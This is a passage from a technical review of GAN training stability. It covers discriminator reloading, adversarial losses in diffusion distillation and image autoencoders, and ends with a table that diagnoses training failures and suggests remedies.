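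Vanishing gradients also remain. When training stalls, Lin and colleagues replace the discriminator with an earlier checkpoint, which they choose by hand. The stages for the largest standard model were:

| Stage | Epochs so far | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 90 | 5.88 |
| Copy the averaged weights back each epoch | 110 | 4.81 |
| Also reload earlier discriminators | 120 | 3.98 |
| Also add guidance and augmentation | 125 | 2.38 |

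The learning rate also changed at each stage, so the table does not isolate the effect of each technique.

The generator's noise here has as many dimensions as its output, so Arjovsky and Bottou's Lemma 1 does not imply that its samples lie on a thin surface. Gradients still vanish, so a discriminator can evidently get too far ahead of the generator without that geometric cause.

In the continuous version, Lin and colleagues also replaced the discriminator's normalization layers with a simpler kind that only rescales its inputs, which made training much more stable.

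### Adversarial losses in diffusion distillation

Diffusion models generate an image in many small steps. Distillation trains a student model to do the same in one or a few steps, often with a discriminator that helps keep the images sharp. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys the variants. In some, the discriminator compares the student's images with real ones, and in others with images from the teacher, the original diffusion model. Many variants add another loss based on the teacher, and some use a pretrained diffusion model's features as part of the discriminator.

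*Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses the paired loss for a narrower task. Its discriminator compares videos that the student makes in n steps with videos it makes in n + 1 steps. *AgentGarten* (2026) adds R3GAN's paired loss to distillation and computes R1 and R2 exactly with less computation. Its discriminator has a small trainable head on a frozen base network. Training needs the penalty's gradient only for the head, so it avoids a second pass through the base's gradient computation.

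*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) is the most direct test of adversarial training on its own. It turned SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss. The discriminator passes images through DINOv3, a frozen vision network, mixes the resulting features with random weights, and feeds them to trainable transformer heads. The one-step student reached an FID of 11.03, compared with 19.29 for SDXL. Its human preference scores were competitive but not the best.

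Each part of the discriminator addresses a training failure. Training with an ordinary transformer head collapsed because standard attention does not limit how much the output can change when the input changes. When Li, You and Huang limited this sensitivity in every trainable component, the same kind of head trained well.

With this head, the FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. The cause seems to be the random mixing, which stayed the same throughout training. Real images scored about 5 higher on average than generated images under the original mixing, but the gap was about 0 under a new random one. The discriminator had adapted to one mixing of the features, and the generator had mostly corrected the errors visible through it. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID to 12.08. Memorization of the training images seems a less likely explanation,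 because two standard augmentation methods barely changed the best FID, which was 14.54 without them and 14.46 and 14.38 with them.

The last change is to apply R1 to each of the discriminator's scores separately. ROAD's discriminator outputs many scores per image, one for each region and feature level, and the usual R1 penalizes only the gradient of their average. If two scores have slopes of 10 and −10 in the same direction, their average has a slope of 0, so the usual penalty is 0 even though both scores are steep. Penalizing each score's gradient separately gives an average squared slope of 100. This change lowered the FID from 12.08 to 11.03, while the noise-based approximation of R1 gave 14.49.

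ROAD uses the classic non-saturating loss and no R2, yet it trains stably. One likely reason is that the student starts from a pretrained model, so it begins much closer to the data than the generator in the StackedMNIST test. Using a larger version of DINOv3 in the discriminator worsened the FID from 12.08 to 16.33. Li, You and Huang attribute this to the balance between the student and the discriminator, and leave the problem to future work.

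*Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) cites such problems as a reason to replace the adversarial loss. It notes that the generator's loss changes whenever the discriminator does, and that the gradient of −log D goes to infinity as D approaches 0. The second point has the same weakness as Arjovsky and Bottou's Theorem 2.6, because the generator's gradient explodes only if the raw score becomes very steep, which is the case R2 addresses.

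### Adversarial losses in image autoencoders

Many image generators work on images compressed by an autoencoder. The autoencoder's decoder usually trains on a reconstruction loss plus an adversarial loss that sharpens details. The reconstruction loss ties each output to a particular image, so the decoder cannot drop whole modes without a large penalty, and the main remaining risk is unstable training.

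The most common precaution is to delay the adversarial loss. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) adds it to the decoder's loss at epoch 8 of 16, and *WeTok* (2025) trains in two stages, with reconstruction first. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) trains its discriminators from the first step, whereas the earlier MAETok waits 30,000 steps. So a delay is useful in some designs but not essential.

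Another precaution is to scale the adversarial loss by

(size of the reconstruction gradient) / (size of the adversarial gradient + a small constant)

where both gradients are with respect to the output image. This keeps either loss from dominating. It can also hide a vanishing gradient. If the adversarial gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its former size, the weight grows by up to a factor of 100, and the decoder receives a push of normal size that may contain little useful information. Anyone monitoring such a run should record the gradient before the scaling.

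The choice of discriminator also matters. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* reports that a discriminator based on a small pretrained vision network stabilized training and kept the decoder from producing adversarial patches, which raise the discriminator's score without looking real. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) addresses training with little data by combining augmentation, a penalty on scores that change under augmentation, and a regularizer based on running averages of the scores.

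Some autoencoders may not need a discriminator. *Latent Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow for Higher-Fidelity Perceptual Face Restoration* (2025) found that a large enough autoencoder for faces performed just as well without the adversarial loss.

### Diagnosing a training run

The discriminator's loss is hard to interpret on its own. When the discriminator cannot separate real from generated samples, the classic loss is 1.386 and the paired loss is 0.693. A loss near zero means that it separates them by a wide margin, but the generator may still have a useful gradient. To narrow down the cause of a training failure, one can also measure the size of the generator's gradient, the slope of the raw score on real and generated samples separately, and the scores of real images that the discriminator did not train on.

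The remedies below are starting points, because the experiments that support them used different networks and datasets. It is best to change one setting at a time and repeat the measurement after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Measurement | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator loss near zero and a fading generator gradient | A near-perfect discriminator, often with the original generator loss | Accuracy on new samples, and the generator's gradient before any rescaling | Use the non-saturating loss or the paired loss with a separate generator loss. If the gradient still fades, strengthen the gradient penalties |
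| Generator gradients that grow and become noisy | A discriminator that is too far ahead and steep around generated samples | Variation of the generator's gradient between batches, and its change with extra discriminator steps | Take fewer discriminator steps or lower the discriminator's learning rate |
| Samples or losses that oscillate | Too little damping, often made worse by momentum | Samples from the same noise over time, and the FID of the current and averaged generators | Add R1 and set Adam's momentum to 0 |
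| Exploding gradients on generated samples | A penalty that acts only on real samples | Average squared slope of the raw score on real and generated samples | Add R2 |
| Missing modes | A loss that scores real and generated samples separately, or a generator stuck on a few modes | Recall, or counts of each class from a pretrained classifier | Use the paired loss with R1 and R2 |
| FID that worsens late in training while the score gap stays wide | Memorized training images, or adaptation to a fixed random view of the features | Score gap on held-out real images and under a new random mixing | Augment the inputs if held-out real images score low. Redraw the mixing if the gap disappears under a new one |
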